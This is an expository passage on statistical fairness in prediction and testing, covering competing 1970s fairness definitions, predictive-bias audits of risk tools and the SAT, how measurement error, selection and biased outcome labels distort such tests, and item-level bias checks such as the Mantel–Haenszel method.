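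Attributing the accuracy gap to base rates therefore doesn't settle whether the model treats group B fairly. If a clinic sends home everyone the model doesn't flag, 20 of every 100 people it sends home in group B are ill, compared with 7 in group A. The developers could answer that the model detects the same share of sick people in each group. Both points are correct, as both sides' points were in the COMPAS dispute.

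The full scores would show where the difference arises. The scores may be accurate, with the threshold hiding the difference. With a threshold of 50%, for example, people with a flag might have an average score of 92% in group B and 78% in group A, and people without one might average 20% in group B and 7% in group A. The scores would then be right for both groups, and the clinic could solve the problem by giving doctors the scores as well as the flags.

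Another possibility is that the scores are accurate for group A but ignore how much more common the disease is in group B. A score of 10% would then mean a 26% risk for someone in group B, and a score of 30% would mean 57%. The developers would have to recalibrate the scores for group B or find an input that explains the higher rate of disease. Both possibilities produce the same table of flags, so an evaluator who has only the flags can't tell which remedy is needed.

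### The rival definitions of the 1970s

Cleary's definition reflects the interests of whoever relies on the prediction, while her critics thought more about the applicants. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole works through a case in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and the same regression line fits both groups. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed if admitted. Cleary's definition treats it as fair to choose the applicants with the highest predicted performance, which would admit 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. Even if every minority applicant admitted succeeded, fewer than 15% of the minority applicants who could have succeeded would get a place, compared with more than 32% in the majority.

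Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number in that group who would succeed. In Cole's example, his rule admits 13.3% of the minority and 21.6% of the majority. Cole wanted people who could succeed to have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Her rule, equal sensitivity, admits 16.4% of the minority and about 21% of the majority. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that machine-learning researchers introduced the same standard in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". In 1973 Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, a rule under which the people selected from each group would succeed at the same rate.

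If selection means getting a flag and qualifying means having the disease, the screening table gives these results:

| Rule | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Share with the disease, at each score | 78% and 7% | 92% and 20% | No |
| Thorndike | Number flagged ÷ number with the disease | 0.90 | 0.76 | No |
| Cole | Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Linn | Share of flagged people with the disease | 78% | 92% | No |
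| Equal selection | Share of the group flagged | 18% | 34% | No |

Thorndike's rule requires 99 flags in group B instead of 84. The developers could comply by flagging 15 more healthy people, which would help nobody. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, identified the underlying weakness, that the rule does not account for how well the test predicts.

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 how the definitions are related. He expressed each one as the correlation that a fair test would have with group membership. Writing r for a correlation, the conditions are

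- Cleary: r(group, score) = r(group, outcome) / r(score, outcome)
- Thorndike: r(group, score) = r(group, outcome)
- a third definition, which Cole's rule also satisfies: r(group, score) = r(group, outcome) × r(score, outcome)
- equal selection: r(group, score) = 0

In the screening table, group and disease have a correlation of 0.14, and flag and disease have a correlation of 0.68. Cleary's condition then requires a correlation of 0.20 between group and flag, Thorndike's requires 0.14 and the third requires 0.09. The actual figure is 0.09. (The formulas strictly apply to normally distributed scores, so with flags they are only an illustration.)

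The first three conditions agree only if the test is perfect or the groups have equal outcomes, and they differ more as the test gets worse. If the correlation between flag and disease fell to 0.3, Cleary's condition would require 0.46 and the third only 0.04. Under Cleary's condition, the score has to account for the whole difference in outcomes between the groups, so scores from a weak test must differ more between groups than scores from a strong one to pass.

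Darlington rejected all four as definitions of fairness. He suggested an institution should decide openly how much it values selecting members of a disadvantaged group. It might, for example, treat a predicted grade of 2.5 for an applicant from that group as equal to a 3.0 for other applicants, and select the people with the best adjusted predictions. If the adjustment is zero, this is the same as Cleary's rule.

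### Why the debate ended without agreement

*The Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to selection fairness in 1976. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick extended the definitions of fairness to cover people a test rejects as well as those it selects. They considered equal specificity, equal sensitivity and specificity together, and equal predictive values for both decisions. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick concluded that group parity was unworkable and could lead to rules that permitted the discrimination they were meant to correct.

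Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible result and choose the policy with the highest expected value. For the screening model, an institution would have to decide how much worse it is to miss a sick person than to alarm a healthy one, and whether reducing a group's disadvantage is valuable in itself. The method makes those choices explicit, but people who disagreed about fairness could disagree just as much about what values to assign.

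Lewis compared three of the fairness rules in 100 simulated samples, each with 900 majority and 100 minority applicants from the same population. Chance variation was similar for all three, and Lewis found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of them. Because both groups came from the same population, the simulation could not show how the rules behave when groups really differ, which is when the rules conflict. Even Hunter and Schmidt, who had argued on the same side about single-group validity, admitted that they could not agree with each other on a definition of fairness.

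The disagreement was partly about what "fair" applied to, since Cleary and Darlington were judging tests, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole were judging how institutions used them. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973) had already separated fair use from test bias. The distinction is also useful for AI models. A hospital can use an accurate risk score to offer extra care or to refuse it, and the calibration curves will look the same either way.

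Cleary's test remained in use as a check on prediction after the debate ended. The US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection define unfairness much as Cleary defined bias, as members of a group doing better or worse in the job than their scores indicate. Separately, the guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as adverse impact, which the employer then has to justify.

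### An audit of a federal risk tool

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, applied the procedure to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people after a federal conviction and which services to offer them. The PCRA adds up 15 items on criminal history, work and education, social ties, drugs and alcohol, and attitudes to give a score from 0 to 18. A review of 53 studies of 19 American risk tools had found only three that compared accuracy by race, and none of them reported a formal test of predictive bias.

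The researchers matched Black and white people by age, sex and type of offence, which gave them 33,074 cases, and followed everyone for at least a year. The share whom police arrested again was:

| Risk category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent offence, Black | Violent offence, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
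| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

Skeem and Lowenkamp relied mainly on arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. The slopes for violent arrests did not differ detectably between Black and white people, but the intercepts did. At the same score, the odds of a violent arrest were about 17% lower for white people than for Black people. The common curve therefore predicts slightly too many violent arrests for white people and slightly too few for Black people. They considered this difference modest and concluded that there was little evidence of test bias.

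That conclusion depends partly on the significance threshold. Because even tiny differences can be significant in such a large sample, the researchers required a p-value below 0.001. For arrests of any kind, the slope test gave a p-value of about 0.0011 and the intercept test about 0.003, so both would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the differences is a better guide than either threshold, and no gap in the table exceeds 4 points.

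Matching people on age, sex and offence helps to isolate race from those factors, but probation officers don't supervise a matched sample. Among all 48,475 eligible people, white people had 26% lower odds of a violent arrest and 19% lower odds of any arrest at the same score. An evaluator who wants to know what a score means in practice should test it on the people who receive it.

The tool's total score predicted outcomes more evenly across groups than most of its component scores did. Among people with the same drug and alcohol score, for example, white people had 36% lower odds of a violent arrest. The total score also reflects other differences between the groups, especially in criminal history, that a single component leaves out.

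Black people also had higher scores on average, 7.4 against 6.2, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference. Using the tool to set punishments could therefore affect Black people more heavily even if every score predicted perfectly. US law calls such an effect disparate impact. Chouldechova likewise argues that COMPAS, the risk tool described earlier, could have a disparate impact even without predictive bias, depending on how and where people use it.

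A tool can also pass this test for one pair of groups and fail it for another. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a judge who interpreted the scores the same way for both would overestimate women's risk.

### How a calibrated score can still be unfair

Scores can be calibrated within each group even if they contain almost no information about individuals. Suppose the developers of the screening model gave everyone in group A a score of 20% and everyone in group B 44%. These scores would match each group's base rate and pass any test of calibration by group. With a threshold of 30%, the clinic would flag every healthy person in group B and miss every sick person in group A.

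Leaving out useful information for only one group does subtler harm. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would succeed at a college. The admissions test works well for the first group, predicting an 80% chance of success for half its members and 20% for the other half. The test is uninformative for the second group, so everyone in it gets a prediction of 50%. All these scores are calibrated. If the college admits people with at least a 60% chance, it takes half the first group and nobody from the second, although the groups are equally able. The college might have identified the second group's strong candidates if it had used a different measure, such as a portfolio of work.

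Cole saw this as a basic flaw in rules based on predicted success. When prediction is poor, these rules in effect raise the cut-off, although one might want to lower it to allow for the uncertainty. Applicants then suffer for the institution's failure to find a good predictor. Under Cole's own rule, the college would have to admit 80% of the second group, so that its capable members have the same chance of admission as those in the first. The college then bears the consequences of poor prediction, which gives it a reason to look for a better test.

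This kind of rule can considerably lower the success rate among those selected. In the college example, only half of the people admitted from the second group would succeed, compared with 80% from the first. The effect is smaller in one of Cole's cases, where the groups had the same average scores and outcomes but the test predicted less well for the minority. Her rule lowered the overall success rate of those selected from 88% to 81%. Applicants who fail may also be left with debt or lose time, which a rule about chances of selection doesn't take into account.

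Calibration tests can't detect missing information of this kind, but an evaluator can compare how widely the scores spread within each group. Scores bunched around the base rate suggest that the model doesn't distinguish between the group's members. The evaluator can also extend the logistic regression with a variable that the model doesn't use, such as a blood test result. If people with the same score have different outcomes depending on that result, and the difference is larger in group B, the developers are leaving out information that would improve predictions most for group B. If nobody has recorded such a variable, the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether group B's outcomes are inherently harder to predict or the developers haven't collected the right data.

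## How errors in scores, samples and outcomes distort prediction tests

Comparing regression lines can mislead even when the evaluator has plenty of cases. The lines can differ for two groups that the test measures equally well if the scores contain random error or if the sample includes only people whom an employer or college selected. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes are worse because they can let a biased model pass and make an accurate one fail.

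### Random error in scores

People who take a test twice usually get different scores. Psychometricians treat each score as the person's true ability plus random error, and define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true ability. In 1971 Robert Linn and Charles Werts pointed out that random error alone can make Cleary's test show bias.

Suppose the outcome depends on ability in the same way in both groups:

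expected outcome = a + b × ability

The evaluator sees only scores. Someone with a very high score probably had some good luck, so the best estimate of their ability lies between their score and their group's average. If the reliability is r in both groups, the estimate is

expected ability = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Putting this into the first equation gives

expected outcome = a + br × score + b(1 − r) × group average

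The slope, br, is the same for everyone, but the last term depends on the group. If the groups' averages differ by d, their intercepts differ by b(1 − r)d.

If b = 0.5, reliability is 0.8 and the group averages are one standard deviation apart, the intercepts differ by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome, even though the test has no bias. With group averages of 0 and −1, two people who score 0, one from each group, have expected abilities of 0 and −0.2. A regression line fitted to the higher-scoring group would predict results 0.1 too high for the other group. Such overprediction is the usual finding for Black students.

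An evaluator can estimate how much of an observed difference comes from random error. The regression gives the slope br, so the expected artefact is

observed slope × (1 − r)/r × d

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.25 × 1, which is again 0.1. If the observed difference is 0.3, random error explains about a third of it.

The 0.1 difference in outcomes between people with the same score is real, and an employer could predict slightly better by taking it into account. But the employer would then be treating two applicants with equal scores differently because of how other members of their groups scored. The difference is misleading only if it is taken as evidence of bias in the test, because the test measures everyone in the same way.

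Slopes can differ for a similar reason. Aguinis and Culpepper show that if a test is more reliable in one group than in the other, the observed slope will be steeper in that group. With a true slope of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the observed slopes would be 0.45 and 0.40. Variables left out of the regression can also shift the slope or the intercept. If good academic advice raises grades and Black students get less of it, a test will overpredict their grades even if it measures ability perfectly.

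### Equal measurement, unequal prediction

The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s that this conflict is general. If groups differ in average ability, a test with measurement invariance will generally show differential prediction. The main exception is a test without random error.

If the trait is whether a person has the disease, the flag in the screening table measures it identically in both groups, because its sensitivity and specificity are the same in each. Yet the flag underpredicts for group B, where the disease is more common, as the derivation implies.

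Millsap's result also means that a biased test can produce identical regression lines. Suppose the test in the earlier example understated the ability of everyone in the lower-scoring group by 0.25 standard deviations. This would lower their predicted outcomes by 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, and cancel the overprediction caused by random error. The lines would coincide, and the test would pass Cleary's check because it was biased against that group. To find out whether a test measures people equally, an evaluator has to examine its items directly.

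### False alarms and missed slope differences

Aguinis and colleagues (2010) formally proved the point that Linn and Werts had illustrated with examples, and calculated how often researchers would wrongly find a difference in intercepts. They assumed an unbiased test with a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 with performance, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' average scores, and a minority group making up 20% of the sample. At the 5% significance level, the error would occur 11.7% of the time with 250 people and 45.8% with 1,500.

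More data makes this problem worse, because the difference that random error creates does not shrink as the sample grows. In the study's simulations, false positives for intercept differences were even more common when the groups' true slopes differed, with rates above 80% in some conditions.

The researchers also argued that earlier studies could easily have missed real differences in slope. Their main example is a 1999 study of the General Aptitude Test Battery with 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, which found no such difference. Test scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.15 among white workers and 0.10 among Black workers. By their calculation, the study had only a 10.1% chance of detecting a difference of that size. To have an 80% chance, it would have needed about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, and much more reliable ratings.

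The 1999 study did not report how reliable the ratings were or how narrowly employers had selected the workers, so the researchers based their calculation on typical values from other work. They took the difference to be detected from the study's own results. A small observed difference always gives low power when used this way, so the 10.1% adds little to the original non-significant result. A confidence interval for the slope difference would have been more useful.

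Aguinis and colleagues argue that even small differences matter when employers test thousands of people. They estimate that using one regression line for everyone in the 1999 data would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers. The number is probably so large because the test predicted performance weakly. Most predictions were therefore close to the cut-off, where a slight shift in the line changes many decisions.

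### Studying only people who were selected

Employers can measure job performance only for people they hired, and colleges have grades only for students who enrolled. The people selected have a narrower range of scores than applicants, which psychometricians call range restriction. It lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes by an amount that can differ across groups.

Suppose a test score correlates 0.5 with later performance among all applicants in each of two groups. A single cut-off admits the top half of one group and the top fifth of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people admitted will be about 0.33 in the first group and 0.26 in the second. A researcher who studied only those admitted might conclude that the test was less valid for the second group, even though it was equally valid for both groups of applicants.

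Selection distorts regression lines less. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) explains that selection leaves the slopes and intercepts unchanged if the true relation is a straight line and selection depends only on variables in the regression. For example, a college that admits everyone above a certain score excludes all the low scorers, whatever grades they would have earned, so the line through the remaining students stays the same, although the estimates become less precise.

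Most selectors also use information that the regression leaves out. Suppose a college interviews its applicants, and half the high scorers in each group interview well. If admitted, those students would earn average grades of 3.0 and the other high scorers 2.5, so the average for all high scorers would be 2.75 in both groups. If the college admits every high scorer from group A but only those who interviewed well from group B, the admitted high scorers will average 2.75 in group A and 3.0 in group B. The test will seem to underpredict group B's grades because the college held that group to a stricter standard. A more lenient standard for group B could make the test seem to overpredict them.

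Standard corrections for range restriction can't solve this, because they assume that nothing outside the data affected who was selected. The 2016 study used such a correction, and its authors acknowledge that they would have needed information from admissions offices to check the assumption.

### The overprediction dispute

Researchers have argued since 2010 about whether tests really overpredict the performance of minority groups, and much of the argument concerns one dataset. The overprediction mentioned earlier, for Black students who entered college between 2006 and 2008, comes from a 2013 study by Krista Mattern and Brian Patterson of the College Board, which owns the SAT. They analysed records for more than 475,000 students and published summary statistics for each college, which allowed critics to reanalyse the data.

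The 2016 study used those statistics and found similar averages. Black students earned first-year grades 0.19 points lower on a four-point scale than white students with the same test scores and high-school grades, and Hispanic students earned grades 0.10 points lower. Women earned grades 0.15 points higher than comparable men, so the predictions were too low for women.

The results varied by college, however. At one, the lines for Black and white students were nearly identical. At another, Hispanic students earned about 0.2 points less than white students at every mathematics score. At many colleges the errors were as large as 0.25 points in either direction, and at some they reached 0.5 points for students with very high or very low scores. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce concluded that an average across colleges is a poor guide to the results at any one of them.

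Jeffrey Dahlke and Paul Sackett disagreed in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021). They argued that researchers should combine the predictors into one score before testing for bias, because colleges let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. When they used a combined score, they found that the familiar pattern of overprediction did generalise across colleges. The College Board funded the study, and Sackett had been one of its consultants, but both sides used College Board data.

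Aguinis and Culpepper replied in 2023 with an analysis that also used a combined score. They compared three models using the AIC, which balances fit against complexity. The model with separate slopes and intercepts for each group was best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Hispanic and white students.

Such complete agreement is surprising. The AIC selects a model with an extra term whenever that term's p-value is below about 0.16, so even if every college had a real difference, it should have selected a simpler model in some of the smaller samples. An earlier analysis of the same samples, by the same two researchers and others, found no significant difference in intercepts in 38% of the Black–white comparisons. That analysis entered the test scores and school grades separately, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

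Researchers dispute whether cognitive tests underpredict or overpredict Hispanic workers' job performance. In 2020 Christopher Berry and his colleagues combined results from 305 samples, with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 white workers, and estimated that the tests underpredict Hispanic workers' performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. In *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Charlene Zhang and Berry himself used 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations.

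The direction can change because it depends on a small difference between two estimates. A test predicts that the groups' performance will differ by

correlation with performance × gap in test scores

If the actual gap in performance is larger than the predicted gap, the test overpredicts for the lower-scoring group, and if it is smaller, the test underpredicts. The average gap in test scores across the 119 studies was 0.76 standard deviations. Suppose the correlation between scores and performance is 0.3 and the actual performance gap is 0.30 standard deviations. The predicted gap is 0.3 × 0.76, or 0.23, so the test overpredicts by 0.07. If a correction for range restriction raises the correlation to 0.5, the predicted gap becomes 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.38, and the test underpredicts by 0.08.

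The 2020 study took its three figures from different sets of research. The later one used only studies that reported all three, which is a clear advantage because the figures then describe the same workers in the same jobs. The two studies also corrected for range restriction differently. Sackett and his colleagues left the gap in test scores uncorrected because about 83% of their studies had tested people already in the job, and they saw little sign of restriction. In-Sue Oh and others objected in 2023 that existing employees were also selected somehow, usually in a way that correlates with test scores. Sackett's group answered that researchers rarely have the information about applicants that a correction requires.

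The two sides largely agree that Black students' college grades are overpredicted on average, but this doesn't show that the SAT overstates their ability. Random error in the scores explains some of the overprediction, though probably not much. Each SAT section has a reliability of about 0.9. With that figure, the earlier example gives an overprediction of 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 0.04 grade points, compared with the observed 0.19. The rest could reflect differences in academic support, course difficulty, or how teachers grade.

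### Testing measurement and prediction together

Researchers usually test measurement and prediction in separate studies. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) tested both with College Board data. They assumed that a single underlying ability accounts for the correlations between the SAT's reading, mathematics and writing sections. They then asked whether Black, Hispanic and white students with the same underlying ability got the same section scores, and whether they later earned the same grades.

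The researchers used two-stage least squares to remove random error. The first stage predicts each student's reading score from the other two sections. Bad luck on the reading section doesn't affect the mathematics and writing scores, so the predicted reading score is free of it. The second stage uses this predicted score instead of the actual one in the regression for college grades.

At the 1% significance level, the mathematics section failed the measurement test in 74.5% of the Black–white comparisons and 29.9% of the Hispanic–white ones. The writing section never failed at that level. On average, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics than white students with the same underlying ability, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 lower.

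These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that the reading section measures all groups equally, because their method needs one section that does. The results therefore show only that the gap in mathematics was larger than expected from the gap in reading. Groups might also differ in mathematical skills that the single underlying ability doesn't cover, perhaps because some groups' schools taught less mathematics. The model would count such a difference as bias in the test.

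Removing random error changed the average gaps in grades only slightly. The gap between Black and white students with the same ability fell from 0.19 to 0.17 points, and the gap for Hispanic students fell from 0.10 to 0.09. About a quarter of the colleges' significant differences lost significance, which Culpepper and colleagues attribute to removing the error. But some of them probably lost it only because the confidence intervals were wider, since the averages hardly moved and two-stage estimates are usually less precise than ordinary ones.

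The researchers also suggest that faulty measurement in mathematics may help explain the overprediction. Where the mathematics section failed the measurement test at the 5% level, 66% of the Black–white comparisons showed a significant difference in predicted grades, compared with 34% where it passed. This explanation is doubtful because a section that understates Black students' ability should lead to predictions that are too low for them, and the predictions were too high. Sample size could explain the association, since tests are more likely to detect differences in both measurement and prediction at colleges with more students.

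### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these analyses treat grades or job ratings as the truth. Random errors in these outcomes do little harm to the comparison, because they make the regression lines less precise but don't shift them in either direction. Errors that depend on the group can shift them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses height as an example. Repeated measurements with a ruler average out to a person's true height, but heights reported on dating websites don't, because men exaggerate more often than women and by larger amounts.

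Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair systems result from confusing what developers want to know with what they can measure. The makers of COMPAS, for example, wanted to predict reoffending but defined it as a new arrest within two years. The two differ when someone commits a crime without being caught or when police arrest an innocent person.

The best-documented case is the health-care system described earlier, which used cost as a stand-in for illness. The software automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for extra help and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for a decision.

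Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, including medical results and costs, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. They counted each patient's chronic illnesses and looked at measurements such as blood pressure.

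Among patients with risk scores in the top 3%, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of comparably ill white patients. Healthcare Dive also reported this difference. The researchers estimated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

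The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness as well as costs, which reduced the bias by more than 80%. This did not require data on more patients, because the problem was the choice of outcome to predict.

An evaluator who compared the original scores with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The same would happen with any label whose bias is identical in the training and test data. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in a group have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 300 of them. A model that learns from the diagnoses will give the group an average risk of 30%, which matches the records. A model that gave the correct average of 40% would seem to overpredict by 10 percentage points, and an evaluator might recommend lowering its scores.

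No statistical test on these data could reveal the mistake, because the same scores, group membership and diagnoses could come from a group in which 300 people have the disease and doctors have found every one. To tell the two situations apart, the evaluator needs other information, such as a thorough medical examination of a random sample from each group. Obermeyer and his colleagues could detect the bias because they had a second measure of health, a count of chronic illnesses. That count also depends on diagnosis, so if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference was larger than 26.3%.

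Label bias is harder to detect in machine learning than it was in Cleary's field. The SAT's developers did not fit its scoring to college grades. If teachers graded Black students too harshly, SAT scores would therefore overpredict their college grades, and researchers would at least see a difference that needed explaining. A machine-learning model trained on those grades would learn to predict lower ones for Black students, and the difference would disappear.

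### Combining several imperfect outcomes

If no single outcome is trustworthy, evaluators can use several. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) treats health as something that can't be observed directly but affects costs, chronic illnesses and measurements such as blood pressure. Its model estimates health from what these outcomes have in common and learns to predict it from the patient's earlier records.

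They tried this on the data that Obermeyer and his colleagues had released. They could not reproduce the commercial system's exact scores, so they first built an approximation whose ranking of patients had a correlation of 0.82 with the original. They then tried the simplest repair, adjusting the cost predictions so that race had no direct effect on them. Black patients still had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, and the difference was only slightly smaller than before. Predicting the underlying health measure instead of cost reduced the difference substantially.

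The method can also estimate how far each outcome misstates health for one group. If Black patients have lower costs than their other outcomes would predict, the model can treat cost as the faulty measure and adjust for it. Psychometricians use the same idea to find test questions that are unusually hard for one group.

The model in effect judges each outcome by how well it agrees with the others, so the result is reliable only if most of the outcomes are accurate. It treats costs, diagnoses and laboratory results as related only because they all reflect health, but they also depend on how often someone sees a doctor. If Black patients have less access to care, all three could make them look healthier than they are, and the model would treat this shared error as the truth. It might even classify an accurate outcome as biased. Boeschoten and colleagues recommend collecting measures that are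 independent of each other. A home visit or a survey of symptoms would add more than another figure from the hospital's billing records.

### Noise and selection in machine learning

The effect that Linn and Werts described also occurs in machine learning when a model's inputs contain random error. Khani and Liang (2019) proved in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that a model's average predictions can be too high for one group and too low for the other. This can happen even when the training data are unlimited, the outcomes are correct, the true relation is the same for everyone, and the inputs contain the same amount of random error in both groups. A model that performs worse for one group therefore does not necessarily have less information about that group, though researchers often assume that it does.

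In one example, the true outcome equals a person's ability, which averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other. Random error in the input reduces the slope of the best-fitting straight line from 1 to 8/11. The line therefore predicts an average of about 1.27 for the first group, which is 0.27 too high, and about 3.45 for the second, which is 0.55 too low.

Adding group membership to the inputs corrects the average prediction for both groups, but two people with the same ability then get different predictions if they belong to different groups. The adjustment can also become outdated. If the groups' abilities later become equal, a model that uses group membership continues to favour one group until new data outweigh the old, while a model without it treats the groups alike immediately.

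Khani and Liang checked the theory by adding noise to three real datasets. More noise produced larger gaps in the average error when the groups had different averages, as with race in data on US crime rates, but not when the averages were similar, as with men and women in data on law students' grades. More training cases would not have closed these gaps. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the inputs more than once to find out how noisy they are, then correcting for the noise. An evaluator with repeated blood tests or interviews for some people can do the same.

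Selection is also a bigger problem in machine learning than in test research, because developers often train the model on the selected people as well as test it on them. A bank, for example, only knows whether people repaid if it lent to them. If it lent to people in group B only when they were almost certain to repay, a model could correctly predict every group B outcome in the bank's records. That would be little evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary applicants from that group. Khani and Liang also use lending to warn that equal performance in a dataset does not guarantee equal performance in use.

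The missing outcomes also hide the bank's mistaken refusals. When it approves someone who defaults, the default appears in its records, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing does. The bank therefore can't tell from its data how many creditworthy people it turns away in each group. Reweighting the approved applicants to resemble all applicants can help if the bank recorded everything that influenced its decisions and approved at least some people of every kind. Otherwise it has to obtain new outcomes, for example by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Hospitals that test only patients who already look ill have the same problem, and they can solve it by testing a random sample of the others.

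## Checking whether test items measure the same thing in each group

A test can be biased against one group and still predict outcomes equally well for both, so comparing scores with outcomes doesn't show whether the test measures the same thing in each group. To find out, an evaluator has to examine the individual questions, which psychometricians call items. The same methods apply when a language model takes the test and the groups are languages or dialects.

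### What measurement invariance requires

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test has it if, at every level of ability and for every group,

P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability)

Once we know someone's ability, in other words, their group tells us nothing more about how they will answer. "Ability" can stand for any trait the test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers work with a model of how each item depends on it. The simplest is a straight line:

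item score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, the loading is how fast the score rises with ability, and the residual is everything else that affects the score, including luck. Researchers fit the model to both groups, then require more of its parts to be equal across the groups at each step and check whether the fit gets clearly worse.

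| Level | What must also be equal | What the evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The general structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | Residual variances | How widely scores vary among equally able people |

Suppose an essay question is worth 10 points, and scores in group A follow the line 6 + 1 × ability. If group B's line is 5 + 1 × ability, people in group B score a point lower on average than equally able people in group A, so group B's average score understates its ability. If group B's line is 6 + 0.5 × ability, its strongest members score lower than equally able people in group A, while its weakest members score higher. If only the residuals vary more in group B, equally able people still get the same score on average,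 but more of group B's able members fall below a pass mark by chance. Meredith therefore thought that fair selection required strict invariance.

Even strict invariance doesn't guarantee that two people with the same score are equally able. The definition starts from ability and asks about scores, whereas an employer or psychologist has the score and wants to know the ability. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out the difference in expected ability between two people with the same total score. Group A's average ability is set at zero and m is group B's. The reliability of the total score is ω, and C is how far the score lies above group A's average, in units of ability:

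difference = m(1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A) × C

The difference in average ability between people in the two groups with the same score is zero at every score only if the groups have the same average ability overall and the test is equally reliable in both. Linn and Werts described the same effect of random error for college grades instead of ability. The difference is often small. On a ten-item scale of psychological resilience, people with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher than people with less education, and the scale's reliability was 0.79 for the more educated group and 0.84 for the less educated group. At the less educated group's average score, the formula gives a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations.

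### Harder questions and weaker groups

For questions marked right or wrong, researchers usually replace the straight line with an S-shaped curve, an approach called item response theory. Each question has a difficulty, which corresponds to the intercept, and a discrimination, which corresponds to the loading. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for equally able members of another.

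A gap in the share of correct answers is not enough to establish differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 85% of strong test-takers and 40% of weak ones get a question right, whatever their group. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B are strong, 76% of group A and about 54% of group B will answer correctly. The gap of more than 20 points comes entirely from the groups' difference in ability, because equally able test-takers do equally well in either group.

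The distinction also applies to AI systems that assess people. In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues discuss models that infer personality from text or video. Women report higher average extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than men, and a model that reproduces those differences may be measuring correctly. The model is biased if it gives different scores to men and women with the same personality. An employer using an unbiased model might still hire far fewer people of one sex, but the dispute would then be about whether to select on personality at all.

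### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The classic test for DIF compares only people with similar total scores across the groups. Here are the results for one question, with 50 people from each group in each of two score bands.

| | Group A, right | Group A, wrong | Group B, right | Group B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test-takers | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Strong test-takers | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

Among weak test-takers, the odds of a correct answer are 30/20 in group A and 20/30 in group B, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Among strong test-takers, the odds are 45/5 and 40/10, which gives the same ratio. The gap in percentage points is 20 among weak test-takers but 10 among strong ones, because the groups have less room to differ when most people answer correctly.

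The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio, giving more weight to bands with more information. For each band, the evaluator multiplies group A's right answers by group B's wrong ones and divides by the number of people in the band. They add these up, then divide by the corresponding sum for group A's wrong answers and group B's right ones:

common odds ratio = (30 × 30/100 + 45 × 10/100) / (20 × 20/100 + 5 × 40/100) = 13.5/6 = 2.25

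The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, converts this to its own scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 2.35, which gives about 1.9. ETS adds a minus sign when the question is harder for the group under study. It then sorts questions into three categories. Values below 1, or not significantly different from zero, are negligible. Values in the top category are at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All others are moderate.

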